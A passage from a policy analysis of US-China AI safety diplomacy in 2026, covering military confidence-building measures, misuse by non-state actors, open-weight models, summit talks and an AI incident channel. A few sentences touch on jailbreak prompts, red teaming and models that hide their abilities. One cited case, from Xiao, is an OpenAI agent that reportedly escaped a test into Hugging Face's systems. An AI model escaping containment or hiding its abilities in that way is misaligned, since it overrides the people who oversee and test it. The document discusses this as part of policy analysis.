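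Sisson concedes there is no reason to expect one method to reduce crises more than another. Sun's combination seems the most practical, because each government at least knows which of its own systems are nearly ready. Neither knows this about the other's systems, so the two would probably start with different lists.

### Kahl's eight measures

Kahl looks for "no-regrets" measures, which would be worth taking even if the two countries never agree on a verifiable limit. None requires a government to give up a weapon.

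| Measure | What each side would do | What it would reveal | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident taxonomy | Sort failures and incidents into shared categories, using Sisson's three rankings | Which failures worry it | Evidence that it reported an attack as a failure |
| Definitions of dangerous actions | Agree what counts as deliberate, accidental or unauthorised disruption or destruction | How it interprets its rival's conduct | Hardly at all, because a definition promises no conduct |
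| Exchange of testing procedures | Share its principles and documented procedures, but no code | How thorough its tests are | An accident that the declared tests should have prevented |
| Notice of exercises | Announce peacetime exercises with AI-enabled systems and report the safety lessons | When it trains, and some weaknesses | Satellites or ships observe an unannounced exercise |
| Procedure for unintended effects | Send a standard message when an AI-enabled system does something nobody intended | That its system failed | Silence after visible harm |
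| Protection of official channels | Never fake the other side's messages, and use agreed checks on voice and text | How its officials prove their identity | A message fails the check, though the forger may stay unknown |
| Human authorisation in routine encounters | Let no weapon fire without a person's approval | Little, unless it has to explain a shot | Records or witnesses, because a shot alone proves nothing |
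| No AI interference with nuclear command | Keep its AI tools away from the rival's nuclear command and communications | Nothing | The victim finds an intrusion and traces it |

The definitions would be hard to apply because they depend on intentions. If a Chinese radar were disrupted near an American ship, the Chinese navy would notice but could not tell whether an American officer ordered the disruption, a program on the ship caused it unprompted, or a solar storm was to blame. Shared terms would still help the two navies ask each other the right questions.

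A standard message would be most useful in the first hours after an accident. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests that the sender could give the time of the incident, the affected sector, its confidence about who was responsible, any signs of a fake, and the steps it had taken to stop the problem spreading. Blame could be settled later. In the fishing boat case, the drone's owner could report a probable software error and say it had grounded every drone of that type.

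Kahl's measure addresses forged messages, which the list that Horowitz and Scharre published in 2021 did not cover. It combines a promise not to imitate the other side's officials, which depends on each government keeping its word, with agreed checks that work even if a government breaks that promise. An officer could ask for a code word that the two sides exchanged in person, or hang up and call back on a known number. The checks would also expose a forgery by a terrorist or a third country.

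Kahl's rule, which requires human authorisation to fire in routine encounters such as when one side's aircraft intercept the other's, is stricter than Horowitz and Scharre's "shoot-second" rule. A drone that mistakes a flare for an attack could return fire under their rule, but under Kahl's it would first need a person's approval. If the drone has lost its radio link, Kahl's rule prevents it from firing and its owner may lose it, though that loss is usually acceptable in peacetime.

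Crewed ships are a harder case, because many carry guns that can automatically shoot down an incoming missile when the crew would be too slow. Kahl's wording covers "any weapons employment", so a captain who followed it literally would have to switch the automatic mode off, which could leave the ship exposed to a surprise attack in peacetime. Navies would probably accept the pledge only with an exception for missile defence, and they would then have to agree on what may be treated as an incoming missile.

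Kahl presents the last measure as a supplement to the pledge that Biden and Xi made in Lima. Both countries would benefit, because a government that fears losing contact with its nuclear forces has a reason to use them early. But the pledge mentions only AI. A government could break into its rival's nuclear network with ordinary software without violating the pledge's wording, and the victim might be unable to tell whether the attacker had used AI.

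In his reply, Sun raises a further difficulty, though about delivery systems rather than this pledge. The same missiles, bombers and satellite links often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An army might use AI to jam a shared satellite only to cut off communications with enemy ships, but it would also interfere with nuclear command. Sun thinks the nuclear and conventional systems often cannot be separated, and prefers better ways of judging what the other side intends.

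### The Chinese replies

Sun wants armed forces to keep detailed logs of errors, sorted by type and effect. Engineers can explain some errors, such as those caused by bad data or a disconnected sensor. For the rest, he suggests regular reports on every case in which a system's decision differed sharply from the expected one. Over time, the records would help to distinguish errors caused by a model's limits from those with outside causes.

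If the surveillance drone's log showed 50 wrong labels, 40 of them in haze, engineers would suspect the training pictures. If most of the errors had happened near foreign ships, they would suspect jamming. A log could also support a government's claim that an incident was an accident. Without such evidence the claim is hard to believe, as the players of the "Blue-Land" exercise discovered. However, a rival would learn from a full log exactly when the drones fail, so a government would do better to keep the log private and share a summary.

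Sun would also vary the degree of human control according to the task. A person should approve or at least supervise nuclear command and the identification of targets for lethal attacks. Some surveillance and logistics systems could eventually run without anyone involved, because their decisions do not kill directly. This line is difficult to draw. In the fishing boat case, the drone carried no weapon, but the captain fired because of its report. The level of control should depend on what people do with a system's output, so a drone that reports to a warship would need closer supervision than one that maps ice.

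The captain also had only the formal control that Sun warns about, because he made the decision without any information of his own. Sun insists that governments must be able to demonstrate human control, but he does not explain how. One way would be to plant false targets in exercises and measure what share of them the officers reject. Officers who approve nearly all of them have only formal control. A navy could share this rate without revealing any code, though the result might embarrass it.

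Xiao's reply focuses more on politics than on technology. She uses the "security dilemma", a concept from the political scientist John Herz (1950), in which states that try to protect themselves make others feel less secure, the others respond in kind, and everyone ends up less safe. In her account, Washington restricts chip exports to protect its security, Beijing sees an attempt to hold China back, and the mistrust leaves little room for talks on AI. She concludes that the two countries have to rebuild basic trust and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as safety principles and best practices.

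Qi, who is also Chinese, doubts that the concept fits. He argues that each country wants to preserve what it has but also hopes that AI will change the balance in its favour. If he is right, reassurance will not be enough. The Cold War agreement on incidents at sea also counts against making trust a condition, and most of Kahl's measures could work in the same way.

Xiao and Sun, both experts at Tsinghua, call for "red lines" but mean different things. Sun means military uses of AI that both countries would renounce. Xiao means sensitive areas in which the two would not try to cooperate, and she asks them not to keep enlarging these areas. American officials could therefore confuse Sun's proposed ban with Xiao's exemption from cooperation.

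Sun comes closest to endorsing an item on Kahl's list, notice of exercises. He recommends advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. Notice of a deployment would reveal more than notice of an exercise, so both armed forces might find Sun's version harder to accept.

### Why offenders look for the laxest model

*AI risks from non-state actors*, by Chan, a member of the American team, addresses a danger that both governments want to reduce. For a few hundred dollars, anyone can use models that program better than almost all people. Chan fears that such models will enable small groups to do harm that once required a state. He is most concerned about biological weapons, because AI could help people make a pathogen and overcome the major obstacle of spreading it.

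The evidence is stronger for some kinds of misuse than for others. In March 2026, Lu, Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua published a Chinese-language collection with the English title *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors*. In it, Sun describes terrorist groups' use of language models as scattered and experimental. One example is a video with an AI-generated newsreader that Islamic State supporters circulated after the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. On biological weapons, Xiao cites a RAND study in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The researchers tested the models in conversation, so the study does not show that a beginner could do the work in a laboratory.

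Chan's main proposal is that the United States and China agree on common guidelines for what models may produce, especially on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Without them, he expects "safety arbitrage", in which offenders look for the least restrictive system in either country. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for an offender with 100 harmful tasks.

| Model | Tasks it is able to help with | Share of these that its safeguards stop | Tasks the offender gets help with |
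|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 80 | 95% | 4 |
| B, lax | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| C, safeguards removed | 40 | 0% | 40 |

Suppose A and B are the only models available. The offender uses B, although A is more capable. If A's developer improves its safeguards to 99 per cent, the offender is unaffected. If B's developer raises its safeguards to A's level, B helps with only 2.5 tasks on average, so the offender goes back to A and gets help with four. A common minimum standard therefore achieves far more than further effort by the strictest company, which is the best argument for Chan's plan.

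### What open-weight models do to the plan

Model C represents an open-weight model. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and retrain it until it stops refusing. In the example, the offender would get help with 40 tasks no matter how strict A and B became. Chan does not discuss open-weight models, and this is the biggest gap in his proposal.

According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor its users, control access to it or withdraw it. A later agreement on safeguards could apply to new models, but not to copies people already have.

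*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a leading model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. When CAISI, the American government institute that tests AI models, and its British counterpart evaluated K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

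The evaluation compared the models' abilities and does not prove that American models are safer. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the evaluators had switched off the system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions of the closed American models. K3 was weaker. On 41 tasks that involved flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its choice, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20. For now, offenders who choose an open model give up some ability, but they will give up less as open models improve.

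Beijing has reasons to keep allowing open-weight releases. Cheung and Wang explain that open weights attract developers abroad who improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power. Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products, and let the government and the army run models offline on secret data. An agreement that banned open weights would require China to give up these benefits, whereas Chan's plan for closed models would not. The United States has no legal tool to control weights once they are published.

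Xiao proposes a compromise in the Tsinghua collection. Developers would test a model for misuse before release and decide how to release it based on what it can do. They could publish the weights of a model with general reasoning and programming skills, but restrict one that proved able to help with chemical or biological weapons. They could also release a model in stages, first to researchers and then more widely. Some Chinese legal scholars want to go further. Huang Li, for example, proposes a list of dangerous abilities and would bar developers from publishing the weights of a model that has any of them.

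Such rules would depend on tests that can measure dangerous abilities reliably. CNAS (2026) warns that if China sets the threshold in the wrong place, an open model that passes will spread around the world. China's commerce ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, but the three-tier system that scholars propose was not yet law in August 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that cyber threats to China's own interests could eventually persuade Beijing to tighten control, but finds no sign that they have.

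An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computers to run them at a dangerous scale. This is a fair point about a lone offender with a laptop, but a better-funded group could rent computers from a cloud company. Sun suggests that cloud companies check the identity of customers who train large models. Governments could extend this check to customers who run these models, and it would still work after the weights were public.

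### Sharing information on offenders

Chan also wants the two countries to tell each other about people who have tried to misuse AI. They could share what these people did, examples of their prompts and the model's answers, what they probably wanted to achieve, and who they may be. If a group used both American and Chinese models, each government would see only part of the evidence and might not recognise the plan. The two countries have already shared a little information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

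The most useful details are also the riskiest to share. If a company shared a prompt that got past a model's safeguards, the other government's hackers would learn how to do the same. The company could reduce this risk by fixing the weakness before sharing the prompt, or by describing the method without the exact words. Sun observes that countries hesitate to share intelligence on terrorism because they fear leaks and compete with each other.

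The United States and China may also disagree about who is an offender. In his essay for the Tsinghua collection, Li Qiang, a Chinese specialist in military law, uses "non-state actor" in the broadest sense, including companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. He lists the use of AI to split a country among the dangers. American officials would not want to pass on a name if Beijing might use it against a peaceful campaigner. A first agreement would be easier if it covered only a few crimes that both countries define similarly, such as attempts to make a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers.

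Li also reports that Chinese industry is drafting standards for sharing information on AI threats, including a common format for describing them. If American companies could read reports in that format, the two countries would not have to develop a new one.

Chan's remaining proposal is for emergency channels, mainly so that one country can ask the other whether an attack that seems to come from the other's territory really does.

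### Three replies to Chan

Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence scholar at Brookings, supports Chan's measures but doubts they will be enough, partly because laboratories and computers are hard to spot. He also proposes screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA, and having society monitor the work of leading scientists. Both ideas are useful because they apply whichever model an offender has used, and even someone with an unrestricted open model would still need materials.

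O'Hanlon then argues that such efforts will probably succeed only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, and calls for China and Taiwan to find a form of coexistence that both can accept. A settlement would make almost every kind of cooperation easier, but waiting for one would delay a modest step against terrorism until governments had solved the region's hardest dispute.

Qi takes the opposite approach and proposes small, separate projects that deal with specific dangers and do not require agreement on political values. The two countries could begin with parallel safeguards on AI answers to chemical and biological questions, limited exchanges between regulators, and joint scenarios in track two talks. Officials would learn to work together, and either side could stop one project without ending the others.

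Qi also thinks the danger depends on more than the model. An AI tool for biological design is most dangerous where laboratories are badly supervised and materials cross borders easily. This is a good reason to help poorer countries with regulation and policing, as he recommends. He opposes broad limits on the spread of AI because they could hold back these countries' development, so he would probably resist a general ban on open weights.

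Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua, considers cooperation between China and the United States necessary but far from sufficient, because offenders could exploit a third country with looser rules, which he calls "security arbitrage". He compares AI with nuclear weapons, which governments have kept from terrorists by controlling materials, making each state responsible for its own companies and laboratories, and agreeing that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Controls on materials are of little use against software that people can copy, but the other two methods could still work. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines first and then promote them through the United Nations.

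He is right that two countries cannot close every gap, but Chan points out that American and Chinese laboratories make the vast majority of leading models, so a standard between the two countries would cover most of the models an offender would want to use. The most important gap for now is open-weight models from companies in those two countries, and a wider treaty would not close it unless both countries agreed to.

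### Which measures one side could start alone

Neither government has to wait for the other on everything. The measures differ in what a government would gain if its rival did nothing.

| What happens if only one side acts | Measures |
|---|---|
| It benefits anyway | Human authorisation in routine encounters; error logs; safeguards on its own companies' models |
| It can start, but most of the benefit depends on a similar step by the other side | Notice of exercises; sharing of testing procedures; no AI interference with nuclear command; information on offenders |
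| Little works until both agree | Shared taxonomy and definitions; standard messages after an accident; identity checks on official channels; emergency channels |

A navy that requires a person to approve every shot is less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever its rival does. Safeguards on model outputs also help when only one country adopts them, because some offenders are too impatient or unskilled to look for another model. A determined offender would switch to the laxer country's models, so the safeguards help considerably more when both countries adopt them.

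Giving notice of exercises is less attractive as a unilateral step, because the government gives up some secrecy and learns nothing in return. The US government has already published policies on military AI, so it may think it has taken the first step on testing procedures. Each side can write its own definitions, as the teams did for their glossaries, but a standard message is useless if the receiving officer does not know the standard.

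The United States and China could start sharing information on offenders without a treaty. If an American company found someone using its model to plan an attack on a Chinese hospital, Washington could warn Beijing without revealing how the company had noticed. Washington would lose little and would learn whether Beijing shared similar warnings in return.

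## The Beijing summit and the dispute over what talks are for, April to September 2026

Most of the experts' measures required Washington and Beijing to be willing to discuss them, but by early 2026 the two governments had held no official talks on AI for almost two years. That began to change on 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which are especially dangerous because developers have had no chance to fix them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public and set up Project Glasswing, which helps selected organisations strengthen their systems. By July the project had 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

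### What reopened the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. In the same article, Jake Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue he had helped to start. The team had shown little interest, he said, but that had "all changed in the past few weeks."

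Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government had long sought a dialogue with the US on AI. In January, before Mythos, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly called for official talks to resume, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Mythos therefore explains Washington's change of mind better than Beijing's interest. Trump's visit to China in May also gave both governments a date to work towards.

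Unofficial experts may have influenced the subject of the talks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published their paper on non-state actors in January. Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* reports that US Treasury officials said before the summit that the presidents would discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that an American group visited Shanghai and Beijing in late April and found a basis for structured dialogue. But nobody has shown that the Treasury took the idea from either group, and Mythos alone would have made officials think about hackers and terrorists.

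### Two accounts of one agreement

Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue during Trump's visit of 13 to 15 May. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", according to the transcript that Geopolitechs published. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue and that the two powers should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". He mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026).

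The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and poultry but not AI. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

Bessent's version gives the talks one narrow purpose. The Chinese version includes the development of AI, so Beijing could use it to bring up American chip controls, which it says hold that development back. Beijing would dislike even more what Bessent's wording implies for open models. If non-state actors must not get hold of a powerful model, nobody can publish its weights, and almost all Chinese models are open. In May, the two governments could agree to talk because they had not yet worked out such consequences.

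Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. By 3 September, no official conversation had taken place and Beijing had not published an agenda, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Meanwhile, American and Chinese analysts argued over what the talks should achieve.

### Talks that lead to limits

McGuire wants the most from the talks. He would count them a success if they eventually led to agreements that limited what Chinese developers could build and put "modest constraints" on American ones. He does not think Beijing would sign such an agreement now, because China is only about eight months behind and expects to catch up. He therefore argues that Washington should talk about safety while closing the loopholes through which Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle advanced chips. He estimates that closing them could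 extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Even then, he thinks, Beijing would sign only if it believed that it could not catch up and that the United States would detect and punish cheating.

McGuire's argument rests partly on history. American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis, but within nine months of it they had agreed on the hotline and the test ban. Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare, so McGuire would use pressure in place of a crisis. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* makes the same comparison but suggests that Mythos has already provided the shock. Mythos was a much milder shock, though, and because it finds holes in other people's software and Chinese institutions are not allowed to use it, Beijing could see reason to build its own such model as well as to talk.

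More pressure could also make China race harder. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while behind. McGuire cites Chinese military strategists who regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and offering China limits when it is two years behind would confirm that view. With so long a lead, the United States would also have less reason to limit itself. McGuire thinks no agreement can be verified at present. He expects better American models to make cheating more likely to be detected, but does not explain how they would find a secret training run.

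### Red lines and regular reviews

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, expects something between limits on AI and conversation alone. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft and use by third parties. The mechanism would succeed if, after an AI attack on a power grid, each government knew whom to call and which acts the other would not tolerate. Each would also have to find the other's denials somewhat credible and believe that the red lines applied to both.

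Model theft would be the worst subject to start with, because Washington would immediately say that China had broken any agreement against it. An agreement on biological weapons would not begin with an accusation. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of systematically "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, and Beijing calls this groundless, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*.

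MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone all red lines until regular contact had restored some trust. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that could provide such contact. It would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents and review each incident afterwards. They model it on the 1998 maritime agreement between the two defence ministries, and argue that such talks last when they are regular and narrow in scope and both sides see some value in them. That model is only partly reassuring, since China cancelled meetings under the agreement in 2022. The reviews are the most promising part of the proposal, since similar ones helped to keep the Incidents at Sea Agreement working.

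### Exchange without a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the talks should be a technical exchange, not a negotiation. Specialists from government agencies would meet often and show each other how they test models and reduce dangers. The talks would succeed if each side's testers learned better methods. They would start with a short list of risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors such as defective code that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure.

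In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Scott Singer also puts testing first. He compares it with crash tests for cars, but notes that a model changes after release because developers update it and users discover new abilities. The two countries could therefore compare how they organise "red teams", people who try to make a model misbehave.

This design requires very little trust. If Chinese testers described a way to catch a model that hides its abilities, American testers could try it on an American model and see whether it worked. The risk is that ministers will lose interest in talks that give them nothing to announce. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns of the opposite risk, that finance ministries will negotiate binding commitments because these look like results. It would accept crisis channels and voluntary norms, which do not require the United States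 to hold back while a competitor carries on.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that the important decisions are domestic. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each government would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would improve the methods and show each side what the other was doing, because leaders who know nothing of a rival's safeguards will assume it has none. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He thinks the United States could learn in return from China's compulsory registration and testing of models, without copying its censorship.

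In Sheehan's view, American officials need not trust Chinese ones. If a Chinese official says his government takes a risk very seriously, the Americans can tell over several meetings whether he has thought about it. This would show what the delegation understands, but a government can ignore its own experts. Openness could also backfire, because a side that discovered its rival really had no safeguards might hurry even more.

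Parallel efforts would not prevent the safety arbitrage that Chan fears. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough and treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

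### Where to begin

Xiao Qian is more concerned with the order of subjects. She begins with misuse by non-state actors, which she thinks offers the clearest chance of early cooperation. The two governments could agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. Malfunctions come second. Xiao cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says an open Chinese model helped contain it. A joint technical group could compare tests, incident reports and rules for releasing models. Social effects, such as those on children and jobs, come last, although she thinks they may be the least sensitive subject.

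Her plan would succeed if it produced a working group that kept meeting and named contact points for emergencies. It would require American officials to believe that Beijing wanted to reduce the dangers and not merely to gain technology or time, and Chinese officials to believe that Washington was not using safety to hold China back. The plan's breadth is a weakness because delegates could spend a year on watermarks and children's chatbots and never reach cyberattacks.

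Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for feasibility and value. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six worked on AI safety in unofficial talks. Both groups considered cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software. The AI safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Misuse involving biological and other weapons, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk scored well when Kimmel combined feasibility and value.

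This gives some support to Xiao's choice of misuse, but 13 people found through one diplomat's contacts do not settle the question. The difference between the groups is more interesting, because it may mean that people in unofficial talks overestimate what governments can do with their ideas. It may also mean that former officials have become too gloomy after years of failed negotiations.

### Chips, sanctions and access to models

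Other disputes between the United States and China could disrupt talks under any of these designs. During the summer Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters, citing cybersecurity, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao, who lists these events, asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

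Her case is also practical, because a Chinese official who argues for cooperation on AI security will find it hard to persuade his colleagues if Washington has just used AI security to justify another restriction. According to AI Safety China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says more broadly that security must not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as threats.

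One American argument for combining talks with controls is that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would release products sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic made this argument in a memo described in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. It has a commercial interest in the argument because the controls hold back its competitors. Bessent told CNBC that Beijing was interested in guardrails because of the American lead, according to Lawder's report on the interview for Reuters. Triolo replies that a strategy which publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

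Talks can apparently go ahead despite export controls, including new ones, though the controls cause friction. China protested against chip controls in Geneva in 2024, but affirmed the nuclear pledge six months later with controls still in force. On 20 September 2026, after a summer of new restrictions, Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent in New York, and the US trade representative said export controls had not been on the agenda. The new restrictions may have delayed the meeting, which took place about two months later than Bessent had predicted, but neither government has said so.

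McGuire also wants to keep controls off the agenda, but his plan still links them to safety. He would tighten them as leverage to get China to accept limits later, yet Chinese delegates could not discuss them at the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander separate the two more fully. They would not use safety talks to limit Chinese abilities or to press China to give up open models, especially since the US government itself encourages them.

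Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, would openly trade the controls for a safety pact. He calls them "an act of aggression" and notes that they have not prevented China from building powerful AI. But Washington could not recover chips once they were exported, while Beijing could quietly neglect safety work that outsiders can hardly check. Sheehan adds that developers will not solve a problem this difficult if they work on it as a half-hearted concession to another country. He would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only that trade.

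Hass and Chan, however, expect Xi to seek a "floor" under American efforts to restrict Chinese AI, and talks that exclude chips do not offer him one. Such talks can therefore succeed only on dangers that China would want to reduce anyway. This makes them much better suited to Sheehan's design and the exchange of testing methods than to limits on development.

China cannot get American models either. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, but in July it still confined the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander think access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they would leave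 it off the agenda because Washington would never accept it. According to Semafor, Senator Richard Blumenthal was wary even of an official dialogue because he thought it would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

The two countries could share software fixes instead of AI models. If an American model finds a flaw in open-source software that both countries use, its operators can send a fix to the software's maintainers. A Chinese bank that uses the software would then be safer without access to the model. Attackers might study the fix and use it to exploit the flaw before everyone had installed it, so its release would need careful timing. Sharing fixes was one of the two topics that Kimmel's former officials considered feasible.

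### Who should be in the room

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who understand the risks of frontier models mostly work in companies, universities and specialist institutes, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a crisis. Ministers can therefore promise to test models without knowing how, and experts who agree on a good test can lack the power to use it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that presidents can open a channel, but nothing will follow unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step.

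In the United States, CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models and has agreements with the leading American developers. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

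An executive order that month invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before releasing them. National security agencies lead the tests, which focus on hacking and use a secret threshold. This arrangement gives the government more expertise, but makes it harder for American delegates to tell their Chinese counterparts when the United States considers a model dangerous.

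China has compulsory tests, run by the Cyberspace Administration, which has spent most of its effort on political content but has begun to consider cyberattacks and loss of control. China's counterpart to the safety institutes is a network of existing organisations. The network does no testing itself, although several of its members do. The foreign ministry can negotiate but cannot direct the army or the security ministries. Sheehan observes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the Chinese officials best placed to deal with Americans often lack power, while powerful officials often don't have the experience or the wish to deal with them.

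Sheehan matches Chinese bodies to subjects, and Asia Society describes the American ones. Together they suggest these pairs:

| Subject | Chinese side | American side | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Cyberspace Administration and its technical bodies | CAISI | The first has little experience of foreign talks, and the second has no regulatory power |
| Help with nuclear weapons | No obvious counterpart | National Nuclear Security Administration, which has tested Anthropic's models since 2024 | Much of the knowledge is secret |
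| Overall AI policy | National Development and Reform Commission | Treasury | Neither specialises in the safety of frontier models |
| Arms control and escalation | Foreign ministry's arms control department | State Department's arms control bureau | Neither commands the armed forces |

Bessent and He Lifeng are natural choices to lead the talks because they already negotiate on trade and have access to their presidents. They would need testers with them, since Bessent's small staff has not traditionally dealt with AI. Analysts heard rumours that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who oversees the internet regulator. Triolo thinks sending such senior officials helps only if both sides also bring specialists in cyber security and AI, including people with experience of the laboratories.

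Companies have to be involved because they know their models best, but they should advise rather than negotiate, since they would profit from rules that burden their competitors. Kimmel suggests that Washington invite written comments from companies and researchers before the talks, as it did for the new Board of Trade.

Xiao wants the working groups to meet online or in third countries, with an assurance that experts who attend will not find it harder to travel or do research afterwards. That assurance will be hard to give to some of the most useful experts. For example, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Asia Society counts among the few Chinese institutions developing serious expertise in evaluation, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025.

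## The incident channel and the pledge on military action, September to December 2026

Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026, during their eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent worked on a channel for AI incidents that weekend. The presidents approved the channel five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington.

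### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
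| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Apart from these differences, the passages are almost identical, so officials probably negotiated the wording together. This was progress since May, when Bessent described a protocol on non-state actors and the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention one.

The two names could still lead to a dispute over which incidents the channel covers. The White House said the leaders had chosen "super intelligence" as the name for the emerging technologies that the arrangement covers. If American officials take this to mean only the most advanced models, they would exclude a fault in a drone's simple image software, which the Chinese text would include. The two sides could avoid the dispute by listing the kinds of system they mean.

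Neither passage specifies who would run the channel, which incidents it would cover or what each side would tell the other. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, Bessent said before the summit that the sides had discussed the dangers of AI agents behaving uncontrollably and of cyberattacks by non-state actors.

Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi said at the White House that AI development should always be under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). An incident channel suited both men because it does not limit what either country may build.

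### The exchange promised for November

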